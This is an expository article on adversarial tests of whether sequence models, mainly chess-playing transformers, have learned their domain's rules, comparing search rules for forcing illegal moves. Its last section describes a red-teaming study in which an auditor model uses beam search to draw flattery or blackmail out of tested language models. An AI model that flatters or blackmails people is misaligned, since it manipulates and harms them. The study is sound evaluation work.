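# Adversarial Sequence Generation as a Test of Whether Generative Models Have Learned the Rules of Their Domain

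## What it means for a sequence model to follow the rules

Adversarial sequence generation is a method for testing whether a generative sequence model has learned the rules of the domain its training data came from. A generative sequence model is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible next item in a sequence. Large language models are the best-known kind. The method uses a second program, the adversary, which builds a sequence without breaking any rules and tries to reach a point where the model's next prediction breaks one. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) proposed the method in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* and tried it on 24 chess models, none of which passed.

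Whether a sequence model has learned the rules or only imitates typical sequences well matters beyond board games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes. If the model had learned the city's layout, it would provide a map without anyone having to survey the streets. Researchers already train sequence models on proteins, genes and chemical compounds, hoping to recover their underlying structure in a similar way. Chess is convenient for testing whether a model has learned the rules, because they are exact and a short program can list the legal moves in any position.

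### From moves to predictions

A sequence model reads and writes tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same tokens as Balogh and Jelasity. Each square is one token, and a move, meaning one turn by one player, is written as its starting square followed by its ending square, so e2e4 takes the piece on e2 to e4. A move is therefore two tokens long, or three when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece, as in a7a8q, where q stands for a queen. The notation does not name the piece that moves, mark check or checkmate, or show the board.

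During training, the network predicts the next token at each point in each recorded chess game by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody tells the network what the pieces are or how they move. Yet to predict a legal move late in a game, as Toshniwal and colleagues point out, a model needs to determine whose turn it is, where all the pieces are, which of them can move, and where they can go.

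Whatever the model has learned of these states and rules is its implicit world model. Definitions of the term vary. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses it to mean a mapping of the world that is ideally a homomorphism, which preserves the world's structure. We can test a model's predictions without choosing between these definitions, because the test uses only the model's output.

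Whether a sequence model follows the rules depends on the decoding policy, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into one output. A greedy policy always takes the most likely token, while a sampling policy draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If a model puts 60% on a legal token and 40% on an illegal one, it makes no mistake there with greedy decoding but makes one 40% of the time with sampling.

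### Soundness and completeness

Balogh and Jelasity write W(s) for the set of valid continuations of a sequence s, meaning all the actions that the rules allow next. Before the first move of a chess game W(s) has twenty members, sixteen pawn moves and four knight moves. After checkmate it is empty. A sequence is valid if each of its actions belonged to W of the part before it, and the empty sequence counts as valid. Their Definition 2.1 then runs as follows, with m(s) standing for the output that the decoding policy m selects after s:

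A model with decoding policy m is sound if and only if m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid sequence s with nonempty W(s).

When one action takes several tokens, the same condition applies to each token. After the token f1, for example, a legal continuation is a square that the piece on f1 can reach. The definition does not require good play, so a sound model may lose every game. It covers every game, including those that no sensible player would play and that the model would never reach by itself. A single counterexample therefore refutes soundness, but a long run of legal moves does not establish it.

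Completeness is the converse requirement, that the model be able to produce every valid sequence. A toy domain shows the difference between the two requirements. A walker starts in the leftmost of three rooms in a row and can step left (L) or right (R). Walls make L invalid in the leftmost room and R invalid in the rightmost.

- A model that predicts R in the left-hand room and L in the other two is sound. It is not complete, because it can never produce the valid sequence RR.
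- A model that gives L and R a probability of one half each, whatever came before, is complete under sampling. It is far from sound, since it sends the walker into walls.
- A model that predicts R after an even number of steps and L after an odd number produces RLRLRL for as long as it runs alone, exactly as the sound model does, and never errs. But once somebody else has walked the sequence RR, it predicts a third R, into the wall.

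An adversary is useful for cases like the step-counting model, which produces flawless output even though the rule it learned is wrong. The fault appears only after a valid sequence that the model would not have produced itself.

Vafa and colleagues set a higher standard, which they call recovery. After any valid sequence, the model must be able to generate every valid continuation and no invalid ones, so recovery requires both soundness and completeness. Since trained networks give every token at least a tiny probability, Vafa and colleagues have to choose a threshold below which a token counts as not generated. Balogh and Jelasity's definition needs no threshold, because it examines only the output that the policy selects. It also puts no limit on the complexity of the rules, while Vafa and colleagues define recovery for worlds with a finite number of states.

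### Why the test aims at soundness

Balogh and Jelasity justify the lower standard with two theorems about learning from examples. In both, a language is a set of strings, so the legal games of chess form a language, just as English sentences do.

The older theorem comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* (abstract reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography). A learner knows that the target language belongs to a certain class. It receives a text, which presents every string of the language at least once, in any order, and it guesses the language after each string. Gold calls the class learnable if some algorithm, for any language in the class, eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it. He found that the class of regular languages, those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, is not learnable from a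 text. With an informant, which also presents strings outside the language and labels them as such, even the much larger class of context-sensitive languages is learnable.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) sets out the logic of the proof. The proof uses the regular languages {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, together with the infinite language of all strings of a's, which is also regular. The learner sees only the string a until it settles on {a}, then also sees aa until it settles on {a, aa}, and the pattern continues. If the learner keeps changing its guess for ever, it has received a text for the infinite language and failed to settle on it. If at some stage it does not settle on the finite language, it sees only that language's strings for ever, and so fails to learn that language. Positive examples alone can never show that a guess was too large.

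Gold's theorem concerns only classes of languages, and one misreading that Johnson corrects is that a single language could be unlearnable in Gold's sense. Any one language is trivially learnable by a learner that always answers with that language. Balogh and Jelasity remark that models both sound and complete are impossible to learn from samples, even for regular languages. Their remark should be read to mean that no single learner can learn such models for all regular languages. It does not rule out a network that captures chess completely.

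The newer theorem, from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), is more encouraging. It keeps Gold's setting, but instead of naming the target language, the algorithm must generate a string from it that has not yet been shown. The candidate languages form a countable list, and each is infinite. The algorithm can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but not whether it belongs to the target. An adversary picks the target from the list and presents its strings in any order, as long as each eventually appears. The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid. The theorem shows that one algorithm works for every such list, target and order of presentation. After some finite number of steps, it outputs only new, valid strings.

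Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the difference with an example in which every infinite sequence of evenly spaced integers is a candidate. Some of these sequences have a smallest member, and others extend forever in both directions. No algorithm can identify an unknown target from this class in the limit. But an algorithm given 3 and 7 can safely output 11, 15, 19 and so on, because every candidate that contains 3 and 7 also contains these numbers.

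In general there may be no such safe set. The algorithm then discards, at each step, the candidates that the examples have ruled out. From the rest, it picks those that lie wholly inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list. These form a nested chain, and the algorithm generates from the last member it has reached. After finitely many steps the target joins the chain for good, and from then on that last member is either the target or a part of it. The algorithm cannot detect when this has happened. It may also end up generating from an ever smaller part of the target, which in the terms of the chess test makes it sound but not complete. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth.

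Strictly, soundness requires the model to continue correctly from any valid beginning that someone else supplies, not just to produce valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also have a version of their result for this task, which holds if every beginning that the adversary supplies has arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate language. They also show that no fixed number of examples can guarantee success at this task, even with only two candidate languages. In their counterexample, both languages contain all strings that begin with a, so the adversary can show any number of those and then ask for a string that begins with b.

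Neither theorem implies anything about a particular trained network. A result "in the limit" puts no bound on when the errors stop, and the algorithm in the proof consults a list of candidate languages, which is not much like training a neural network. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume infinite languages, whereas Balogh and Jelasity train on chess games of at most 150 moves, a set that is enormous but finite. The theorems do support soundness as a reasonable goal where completeness may be too much to ask, but whether a given network is sound has to be tested.

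### The share of legal predictions

The obvious test is to show the model the beginnings of real games and count how often its top prediction is legal. Vafa et al. trace this approach to Toshniwal et al. for chess and Li et al. for Othello.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained a network on 200,000 chess games and gave it 1,000 unseen beginnings of 51 to 100 moves, each followed by the starting square of a piece. The network had to supply the ending square. If the piece on f1 is a bishop, an answer of g1 suggests that the model has misidentified the piece, since a bishop cannot move sideways. The top answer was legal in 97.7% of cases when the starting square belonged to the piece that moved next in the actual game, and in 91.9% of cases when it belonged to another piece that could legally have moved. To test whether the model could identify all of a piece's legal moves, the researchers took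 as many of its top answers as the piece had legal ending squares. Only about 85% of these answers were legal. The researchers attributed the gap to the training data, since players in real games choose meaningful moves and leave most legal ones unplayed.

Othello has simpler rules. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's. Li and colleagues asked their network for a next move at every step of every held-out game. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time when it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and 5.17% of the time when it was trained on championship games. The championship set was also more than a hundred times smaller, so the difference may not be due to the type of game alone. An untrained network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li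 and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible play. The network trained on the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%.

These figures show that the networks had learned a great deal, but not that they were close to knowing the rules. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone has made four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board. Yet with 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of all states.

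Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states, and in all of those every prediction is legal. But an adversary can keep dropping discs into one column until that column is full, and from then on the model gives a seventh of its probability to an illegal move.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if its next-token predictions are exactly right after every valid sequence. But a model can predict the next token correctly almost every time without having learned anything about the state, so their tests compare longer continuations.

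Small error rates also add up over a game. Balogh and Jelasity trained a network by ordinary next-token prediction on ten million random games, and it made a legal move 99.86% of the time on 10,000 unseen games. In a game of 150 moves, one player makes 75. If errors were independent, the chance of making all 75 without a mistake would be 0.9986⁷⁵, or about 90%, so roughly one game in ten would include an illegal move. Their network trained on 500,000 high-quality games made a legal move 96.40% of the time, and by the same calculation it would make at least one illegal move in about 94% of such games.

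Errors probably cluster in certain kinds of position rather than occurring independently, and an average over ordinary games cannot show which kinds. If a model made all its mistakes in one rare kind of position, any game that reached such a position would contain an error, most other games would contain none, and the model could still score 99.86%. An opponent who could find those positions would cause errors in far more than one game in ten. Balogh and Jelasity's strongest adversary drew an illegal prediction from this same network in 97.2% of 1,000 runs, counting a false end of the game as illegal.

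## Preparing the test

Before any search, the tester has to choose a program to check whether moves are legal, a way of turning the model's tokens into a move, an order of play, a set of starting points, and a definition of failure. The meaning of a figure such as 97.2% of 1,000 runs depends on these choices.

### The validity checker

A validity checker is a program that computes W(s), the set of valid continuations, for any valid sequence s. The test uses it twice in every round, first to restrict the adversary to valid moves and then to check whether the model's reply is valid.

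A chess checker has to track the history of the game as well as the positions of the pieces. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, is legal only if neither has moved. When a pawn advances two squares, an enemy pawn beside it can capture it "en passant", as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. Two games can therefore reach the same arrangement of pieces and still have different legal moves. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) had models predict the state of a game after each move. That state includes the 64 squares, whose turn it is, the remaining castling rights, any possible en passant capture and two move counters. It omits the earlier positions, which a checker needs to recognise a draw by repetition. Replaying the whole sequence from the start is the safest way to check it.

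Both Toshniwal and colleagues and Walker and Lyons used python-chess, an open-source library that generates legal moves and detects the end of a game. Even a widely used library can contain errors. Before version 0.13.3, python-chess listed some illegal en passant captures as legal. An en passant capture removes two pawns from the same row at once, and the library did not check whether those pawns were all that stood between the capturing player's king and an enemy rook. In that position, the capture is illegal because it leaves the king in check.

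If the checker accepts illegal moves, the adversary may play one and invalidate the sequence, and the model's own illegal moves may go undetected. If the checker rejects legal moves, it reports correct replies as failures. These errors matter more in an adversarial test than in an ordinary accuracy test. A rare bug barely changes an average over thousands of ordinary games, but a search for replies outside W(s) will tend to find the positions where W(s) is wrong.

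Programmers usually test a move generator with a function called perft. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft* page explains that perft plays out all legal sequences of a given length and counts them, and the programmer compares the total with a known value. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two, and 4,865,609 of five. The last figure comes from output of the chess engine Stockfish shown in the wiki. Nobody can castle before the seventh move or promote a pawn before the ninth, so the programmer should also count from later positions.

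Perft does not cover draws by repetition, lack of progress or insufficient material, so these need separate tests. Until version 0.22.2, python-chess treated a promoted piece as different from an original piece of the same type when it looked for repeated positions. A correct checker can also become wrong when the rules change. The python-chess developers had to revise their test for fivefold repetition when FIDE, the international chess federation, changed that rule.

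For some draws, the checker should also follow the same convention as the training games. Since July 2014, a game has ended automatically when a position occurs for the fifth time, whereas a third occurrence only entitles a player to claim a draw. Walker and Lyons ended their randomly generated games as soon as a player could claim a draw. If the training games stopped at the third occurrence and the checker allowed play until the fifth, a model could fail the test for correctly reproducing its training data.

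### From tokens to a reply

A chess move is two or three tokens long, but the test judges it as a whole because a legal starting square may be followed by an impossible ending square. Toshniwal and colleagues at first put a separator between moves, but dropped it because the models did no worse without it and trained faster on the shorter sequences. The test program therefore has to determine where a reply ends. It can check the first two tokens against the checker's list of legal moves and request a third if they match a promotion.

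Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step, does not always produce the most likely move. Suppose a model playing Black gives a probability of 0.6 to e7 as the starting square and 0.4 to d7. After e7 it gives 0.5 to e5, its top choice, and after d7 it gives 0.9 to d5. The whole move e7e5 then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and d7d5 has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding still outputs e7e5, because it chooses the starting square first. It would produce the most likely move if each move were a single token, as in the encoding that Walker and Lyons use for their input. That encoding needs 20,480 tokens to cover every combination of starting square, ending square and promotion, but only 1,968 of these occur in their ten million training games.

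Soundness depends on both the model and its decoding policy, so the tester has to fix the policy in advance. Balogh and Jelasity use greedy decoding in their main experiments, which means the same sequence always produces the same reply and anyone can reproduce a failure. They also tried sampling from the model's four most likely tokens, averaging the results over three random seeds. The policy can make a large difference. Against a network trained by next-token prediction on 16 million human games, their strongest adversary succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs with greedy decoding and in 65% with sampling.

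A decoding policy could also remove illegal moves before choosing. Any model would then be sound, but only because the checker had supplied the rules. The evaluation script for a chess challenge on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, checks that entrants do not use python-chess to filter their moves. It also records how often a model's move is legal on the first try and how often with retries. Only the first try is relevant to soundness, since a retry gives the model information about the rules.

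### Who moves, and from where

In the chess test, the adversary plays White and the model plays Black. The adversary chooses the odd-numbered moves, and the model replies with a₂ᵢ = m(a₁…a₂ᵢ₋₁), where aᵢ is the i-th move of the game. In a domain with only one actor, such as the taxi routes studied by Vafa and colleagues, the adversary may write the whole sequence. It then gets the model's prediction at every step but does not have to follow it.

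The order of play affects which faults the test can find. An adversary that writes the whole sequence can expose the step-counting model of the three-room walker by stepping right twice. But if the adversary and the model take turns from the start, the adversary steps right, the model steps back left, and the adversary can only step right again, so they repeat these moves forever without an error.

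The test has the same limitation in chess. After the opening, it reaches only games in which Black plays as the model would, and it never checks the model's predictions for White. Soundness also depends on those cases, so a model that passes the test could still fail in games that the test cannot reach.

With greedy decoding, the model makes no random choices. If the adversary makes none either, every run from the same starting position produces the same game. Balogh and Jelasity therefore begin each run with a warm-up prefix, a valid opening that neither the adversary nor the model chooses. They took 1,000 distinct openings from the training data of the model under test. Each opening has ten moves, five by each player, so White moves next.

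A warm-up prefix can also expose a fault that alternating play alone would miss. If the walker has already taken one step right in the prefix, the adversary can add a second, and the step-counting model then moves the walker into the wall even though the model and adversary are taking turns.

When the openings come from the training data, a failure cannot be attributed to an unfamiliar opening. Unfamiliar openings make a harder test, which is useful for models that seem to pass with familiar ones. Using openings from the training data complicates comparisons between a model trained on random games and one trained on human games, because the two start from different kinds of openings. A difference between their failure rates may partly reflect those openings.

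### Failure and the end of a run

A reply counts as a failure if the game is still going on and the reply is not a legal move. Most failures are properly written moves that the rules forbid. Others are malformed moves, such as e8q, which names one square instead of two. The model may also produce the end-of-game token while legal moves remain.

Balogh and Jelasity count false endings as failures and report them separately from illegal moves. Counting them is less obviously right than counting illegal moves, since real players resign and agree to draws. In the collection of 16 million human games, about 70% end before the rules require it, usually right after a serious mistake, so a model that predicts an early end may have learned something true about human players. But if an early end were always valid, a model that ended every game immediately would be sound.

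The opposite error, continuing after checkmate, does not count, because W(s) is then empty.

A run stops at the first failure or when the game ends under the rules. In practice it also needs a length limit, because a network can process only a limited number of tokens. The network of Toshniwal and colleagues can process at most 512, so they removed games of more than 150 moves from their data. Balogh and Jelasity used the same limit for their training games but let test runs continue past it.

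Legal play without a purpose can last much longer than that. Walker and Lyons's random games average 328 moves, compared with 69 for their human test games. The tester has to decide whether to count failures beyond the length of the longest training game. The tester should also record the move at which each failure occurs, so that readers can separate early failures from late ones.

### The complete test

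With these choices made, the test is a short loop. The function f scores each of the adversary's legal moves, and the adversary plays the one with the highest score. For example, f might return a random number or the probability of an illegal reply.

```
Inputs: model M, decoding policy m, validity checker W,
        warm-up prefixes P, search rule f, length limit L

failures = 0
for each prefix p in P:
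    s = p
    while W(s) is not empty and length(s) < L:
        a = the action in W(s) that maximises f(M, s + a)
        s = s + a                  # adversary's move, always valid
        if W(s) is empty:
            stop this run          # game over, no failure
        b = m(s)                   # model's complete reply
        if b is not in W(s):
            record s and b
            failures = failures + 1
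            stop this run
        s = s + b                  # omit in a one-player domain

attack success rate = failures / number of prefixes
```

In a one-player domain, the tester leaves out the line that adds the model's reply to the sequence, so the adversary writes every step after the prefix. The final line gives the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the adversary gets the model to make an invalid prediction.

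Formally, the adversary succeeds if it finds a valid sequence s* such that

W(s*) ≠ ∅ and m(s*) ∉ W(s*).

This is the exact negation of soundness. With greedy decoding, another researcher can confirm the result by giving s* to the model and checking its reply, without repeating the search. Checking the reply with a second, independently written checker would also catch most errors in the first checker.

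### The released models

Balogh and Jelasity have published their code, datasets and models, so others can run the test without training a network. Training each model took between 70 minutes and 37 hours on one Nvidia H100 AI processor. Their *chess-models* repository on Hugging Face contains 48 chess models under the permissive MIT licence. The 24 models from the main experiments use the GPT-2 architecture and have 86 million parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts). The other 24 use the newer LLaMA architecture with the same depth and width, so others can check whether the failures are specific to GPT-2.

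Each architecture has six folders, one per training set, with four models in each. One model was trained on ordinary next-token prediction, and another was trained to spread its probability evenly over all legal tokens. The other two combine these objectives with a joint probe, a small classifier trained alongside the model to predict the board position from the model's internal activations.

The 24 models without a joint probe each come with a separate one. Balogh and Jelasity trained each separate probe after its model, on 50,000 games from that model's training set, and left the model unchanged. The test loop needs no probe, but one of their adversaries uses one to choose moves. Rerunning the GPT-2 experiments is safest with version 4.55.3 of the Transformers software library, since the researchers do not guarantee that their code works with any other version.

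## How the search chooses its moves

The strength of the adversary depends on f, the function that scores its legal moves. An ideal f would favour any move that starts a valid sequence ending in an illegal reply. Computing it would mean trying every valid sequence, and chess has far too many, so the adversary needs an f that takes less computation. Balogh and Jelasity compared five versions: three attacks, and two simple baselines that show whether the attacks are worth the extra computation.

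In the formulas below, s is the sequence so far, a is a legal move the adversary could add, and s + a is the sequence after that move. M(b | s) is the probability the model assigns to the whole move b after s, calculated as the product of the probabilities of the move's tokens.

### The five rules and a variant

The most direct rule tries each legal move and examines how the model would probably reply. Balogh and Jelasity call it the Illegal Move Oracle (IMO):

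f(s + a) = max M(b | s + a), over all b ∉ W(s + a)

The score of a move is the probability the model gives to the most likely illegal reply. IMO takes a lot of computation because the model has to process every candidate move. If White has 30 legal moves, the model must process 30 sequences to give the probabilities of Black's starting squares, and then more sequences for the ending squares. Balogh and Jelasity's program saves time by processing these in batches of 128. IMO also needs the model's probabilities, so a tester who can see only the moves the model outputs cannot use it.

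An implementation of this rule has to handle moves that end the game separately. After checkmate, W(s + a) is empty, so the formula treats every reply as illegal and gives the checkmating move a very high score, even though the run then stops without a failure. Moves that end the game should instead get the lowest score, so that the adversary plays them only when it has no other move.

The Board State Oracle (BSO) uses a probe to decode the model's apparent representation of the board, and examines that instead of the model's reply. The probe assigns each of the 64 squares to one of 13 classes: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece in either colour.

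f(s + a) = L(s + a)

Here L is the probe's classification loss, which grows as the probe gives less probability to the true contents of the squares. BSO plays the move after which the decoded position is most wrong. If the model relies on this position to choose its reply, errors in it should produce illegal moves. For each legal move, BSO runs the model once and then the probe, and it works only on models whose activations the tester can read.

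Adversarial detours (AD) come from Vafa and colleagues. In their taxi experiments they replaced the model's next turn, with a fixed probability, by the valid turn that the model ranked lowest, though random valid turns usually did nearly as much damage. In the chess version, the adversary plays the least likely legal move on every turn:

f(s + a) = −M(a | s)

The formula does not account for the reply. It assumes that moves to which the model assigns low probability will lead to positions unlike those in its training games, where it may be less reliable. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that a single forced turn on the taxi map did no special harm, but repeated forcing led to situations that were very rare in training, with the taxi still far from its destination late in the ride. A chess game has no destination, which may be one reason AD gains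 less in chess.

For the baseline of random moves (RM), f returns a random number, and the adversary does not consult the model at all. The other baseline, the sequence model move (SMM), is the exact opposite of AD:

f(s + a) = M(a | s)

In SMM, the adversary plays the legal White move to which the model assigns the highest probability. In effect, the model generates the moves for both sides, and the adversary only replaces White's illegal moves with legal ones. Balogh and Jelasity consider SMM more of a benevolent oracle than an attacker. By their count, SMM and AD each need one run of the model per turn.

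They also tested a variant of IMO that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, where the original takes only the largest:

f(s + a) = Σ M(b | s + a), over all b ∉ W(s + a)

This suits a model that samples its replies, since any of the illegal ones may come up. Their program counts only the replies that top-k sampling could produce, which are those where each token is among the k most likely. With k = 4, there are at most 16 two-token replies.

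### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The adversary has three legal moves, x, y and z, and each reply is a single token, so greedy decoding always gives the most likely reply.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the move | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Probabilities of illegal replies | 0.06 and 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.28 |
| Probability of the likeliest legal reply | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
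| Probe loss after the move | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rules that choose the move | SMM, BSO | IMO | AD, summed IMO |

IMO compares 0.06, 0.50 and 0.30, and plays y. It wins immediately against greedy decoding, because the illegal reply has a probability of 0.50 and the best legal reply only 0.45.

The summed variant compares totals of 0.08, 0.50 and 0.58, and plays z because it has the highest total. AD also plays z, but only because the model gives that move the lowest probability. Greedy decoding still produces a legal reply to z, since the legal reply, at 0.40, is the most likely single reply. A model that samples from all its probabilities fails 58% of the time after z, compared with 50% after y.

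SMM plays x because the model gives it the highest probability, and BSO plays x because the probe's error is largest there. After x, the model replies legally under greedy decoding and illegally 8% of the time under sampling. An adversary that chose at random would win a third of the time against greedy decoding and about 39% of the time against sampling, so random choice does better than BSO in this example.

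IMO succeeded with y only because the illegal reply was more likely than every legal one, a condition its formula does not include. Suppose y is unavailable but there is a fourth move, w, after which one illegal reply has a probability of 0.28 and eight legal replies have 0.09 each. With greedy decoding, the model would answer w with the illegal reply. But IMO misses this immediate win and plays z, because z's 0.30 is more than w's 0.28.

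Subtracting the probability of the most likely legal reply would correct this. The score of w becomes 0.28 − 0.09 = 0.19, and the score of z becomes 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. Any move with a positive score wins immediately. This is still inexact in chess notation, because greedy decoding may not output the most likely whole move. The tester can avoid the problem by decoding the model's reply to each candidate and checking whether it is legal, then using IMO's score only if no candidate wins immediately.

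### Which rules find the most failures

With greedy decoding, IMO had the highest success rate against every one of the 24 GPT-2 networks. Its lead is small where the network is poor. Against the network trained by next-token prediction on 500,000 random games, IMO succeeded in 99.6% of runs and random moves in 95.4%, so almost any legal play is enough to refute that network. The rules differ much more against the network trained in the same way on ten million random games:

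| Rule | Success with greedy decoding | Success with sampling | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | 97.2% | 95.8% | 28.7 |
| Summed IMO | 99.4% | 97.9% | – |
| RM | 67.3% | 70.3% | 0.9 |
| BSO | 54.1% | 70.6% | 15.9 |
| AD | 51.6% | 94.4% | 1.5 |
| SMM | 17.2% | 31.5% | 0.9 |

Sampling here means drawing each token from the model's four most likely, and the times come from the sampling runs.

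Balogh and Jelasity conclude that AD performs about as well as random play. They suggest that most moves to which a model gives a low probability are essentially random to the model. Their conclusion fits the greedy-decoding results for the eight networks trained on 500,000 or two million random games, where AD and RM are never more than four percentage points apart. It fits less well for the network in the table, against which AD does clearly worse than random moves with greedy decoding and far better with sampling. The move z in the worked example suggests a possible reason. Unlikely moves may lead to positions where the model spreads its probability over many replies. The top reply is then often still legal, but the illegal replies have a large total probability, so sampling is more likely to pick one.

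BSO did worse than random moves against all twelve GPT-2 networks trained on random games, again with greedy decoding. Against five of the twelve, it also did worse than SMM, which is hardly an attack. For example, on the network trained to spread its probability over all legal moves in the two million games, BSO succeeded in 85.8% of runs and SMM in 94.3%. BSO did achieve its immediate aim of making the probe err more often than in ordinary games. Its poor results despite this suggest that the decoded position has little influence on the model's moves.

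SMM is generally the weakest rule in the table, but it did better than RM, AD and BSO against the network trained by next-token prediction on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site. SMM succeeded in 28.7% of runs, compared with 10.7% for RM, about 7% for AD, about 6% for BSO and just under 40% for IMO. Most of SMM's successes there were false endings of the game. Human players often resign, and an adversary that plays the moves the model ranks highest keeps the game close to those the model was trained on.

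An even simpler test is to let the model write both sides after the warm-up prefix and wait for an illegal move by either. Against this Lichess network, it found a failure in 42.7% of runs, slightly more than IMO. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the simpler test also counts illegal moves the model makes as White. The test is still worth including because it takes little compute, especially for a model trained on human games. Against the random-game network in the table, it found a failure in only 26.3% of runs.

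Some of the differences may come from game length. SMM's runs against that network averaged only 46.7 moves after the prefix, although 83% of them ended without a failure, while RM's averaged 106.5. A rule that leads to an early checkmate or draw gives the model fewer chances to make an error, so a low success rate need not mean that each of the rule's moves is easy to answer.

The ranking for the LLaMA networks is similar to that for GPT-2, with IMO strong and BSO weak in both. For the LLaMA network trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games, the success rates with greedy decoding were 97.9% for IMO, 72.6% for AD, 70.3% for RM, 52.5% for BSO and 28.5% for SMM.

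In theory, the summed variant should do better than IMO against sampling and slightly worse against greedy decoding. Balogh and Jelasity report roughly the reverse overall, with the variant succeeding marginally more often against greedy decoding and somewhat less often against sampling. Against the Lichess network, it succeeded in 48.1% of runs with greedy decoding, about ten percentage points more than IMO. With sampling, it succeeded in 56.1%, compared with IMO's 65.4%.

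Even this reversed pattern has exceptions. The variant did better than IMO against the network in the table, under both greedy decoding and sampling. It did worse under both against the network trained on the same ten million games to spread its probability over all legal moves, scoring 96.7% to IMO's 99.2% with greedy decoding and 90.4% to 97.4% with sampling.

Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the cause is a mismatch between the adversary, which scores whole moves, and the model, which decodes one token at a time. Another possible cause is that both versions of IMO consider only the next reply. The move most likely to produce an error now may lead to a position where errors are harder to produce, and a run can last for dozens of moves.

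### What the search costs

Each run with IMO against the network in the table takes 28.7 seconds, so a test of 1,000 runs takes about eight hours on one H100 processor. The same test with AD takes about 25 minutes. Balogh and Jelasity say IMO needs 10 to 20 times as much computation as rules that run the model once per turn, a ratio they consider normal for adversarial attacks in other fields.

BSO is surprisingly slow. It evaluates the model once for each legal move and then computes the probe's loss, while IMO evaluates the model at least once for each legal move. Against the next-token network trained on 500,000 random games, BSO took 10.9 seconds per run and IMO took 7.9. The difference is partly due to programming, because Balogh and Jelasity say that their BSO program could be faster, whereas they had already optimised IMO. RM's adversary does not use the model, but a run still takes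 0.9 seconds because the model has to produce its own replies.

Times also depend on the network being attacked, because a successful attack stops early. IMO therefore takes less time against a poor network than against a good one.

A tester who wants only to refute soundness can try the faster rules first. Against the network in the table, RM, SMM and AD together take about 3.3 seconds per prefix, and IMO is then needed only for the prefixes where all three fail. When comparing networks, it is better to run every rule on every prefix and report each rule's results separately, because otherwise the success rate depends on which rules the tester included.

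### Looking further ahead

A one-step rule cannot guide the search when the fault is several moves away. Cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows is an extreme example. If the model gives every column the same probability, every move has an IMO score of zero until one more disc would fill a column. An adversary that breaks these ties at random spreads its discs over the columns and needs about 6,700 moves to fill one, while an adversary that plans ahead can fill one in 1,000 by always choosing the same column.

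Chess models can have similar faults. Suppose a model handles ordinary positions well but loses track of the board after White promotes a pawn to a knight. White must first push a pawn across the board, and those pushes may not make an illegal reply any more likely, so IMO might never play them.

Go provides a real example of a long trap, although the victim there loses games rather than breaking rules. *Adversarial policies in Go* presents games by an adversary trained against KataGo, a Go program. The adversary leads KataGo to form a large circular group of stones and then to let the group be captured. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, a version about as strong as a top-100 European professional. The early stones in such a circle are useful only because of what happens much later, so a rule that scores the next reply would not favor them.

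The obvious remedy is to search more moves ahead, but the number of sequences to examine grows quickly. With greedy decoding, the model has only one reply to each sequence, so the number grows only on the adversary's turns. If White has 30 legal moves each time, looking one move ahead means examining 30 sequences, two moves 900 and three moves 27,000. At the speed of IMO in the table, searching two moves ahead would take around 14 minutes per run, if the runs lasted equally long. A thousand runs would take ten days, or most of a year with a three-move search.

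Beam search limits this growth by keeping only a fixed number of promising sequences after each turn. IMO already scores every legal move, but it keeps only the best one and cannot go back. A beam of four would keep the best four sequences, so if one led to a draw, the others would remain. Each run would take roughly four times as long, or two minutes.

No published work seems to have tried beam search on the chess test. The closest trial is *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026), which searched for harmful behaviour in language models. One language model, the auditor, wrote messages to the model under test to bring out a behaviour such as flattery or blackmail. Another scored the conversation from 0 to 1 for that behaviour. At each of twelve turns, the search kept four conversations and tried two new messages in each, for a total of 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 replies per audit.

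The baseline was the auditing tool Petri, given the same token budget. In Petri, the auditor follows a conversation and decides for itself when to go back and try something else. Across 18 behaviours, beam search raised the highest score in an audit over Petri's by 0.15 to 0.24 on average, depending on the tested model's size, even when it chose at random which four conversations to keep. A substantial part of the benefit therefore came simply from following several conversations.

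A wider search does not help much if every candidate has the same score, as in Connect-4. Jao and Lampinen therefore also estimated how promising each conversation was for later turns. They first gave each recorded conversation a value at every turn, working backwards from its end:

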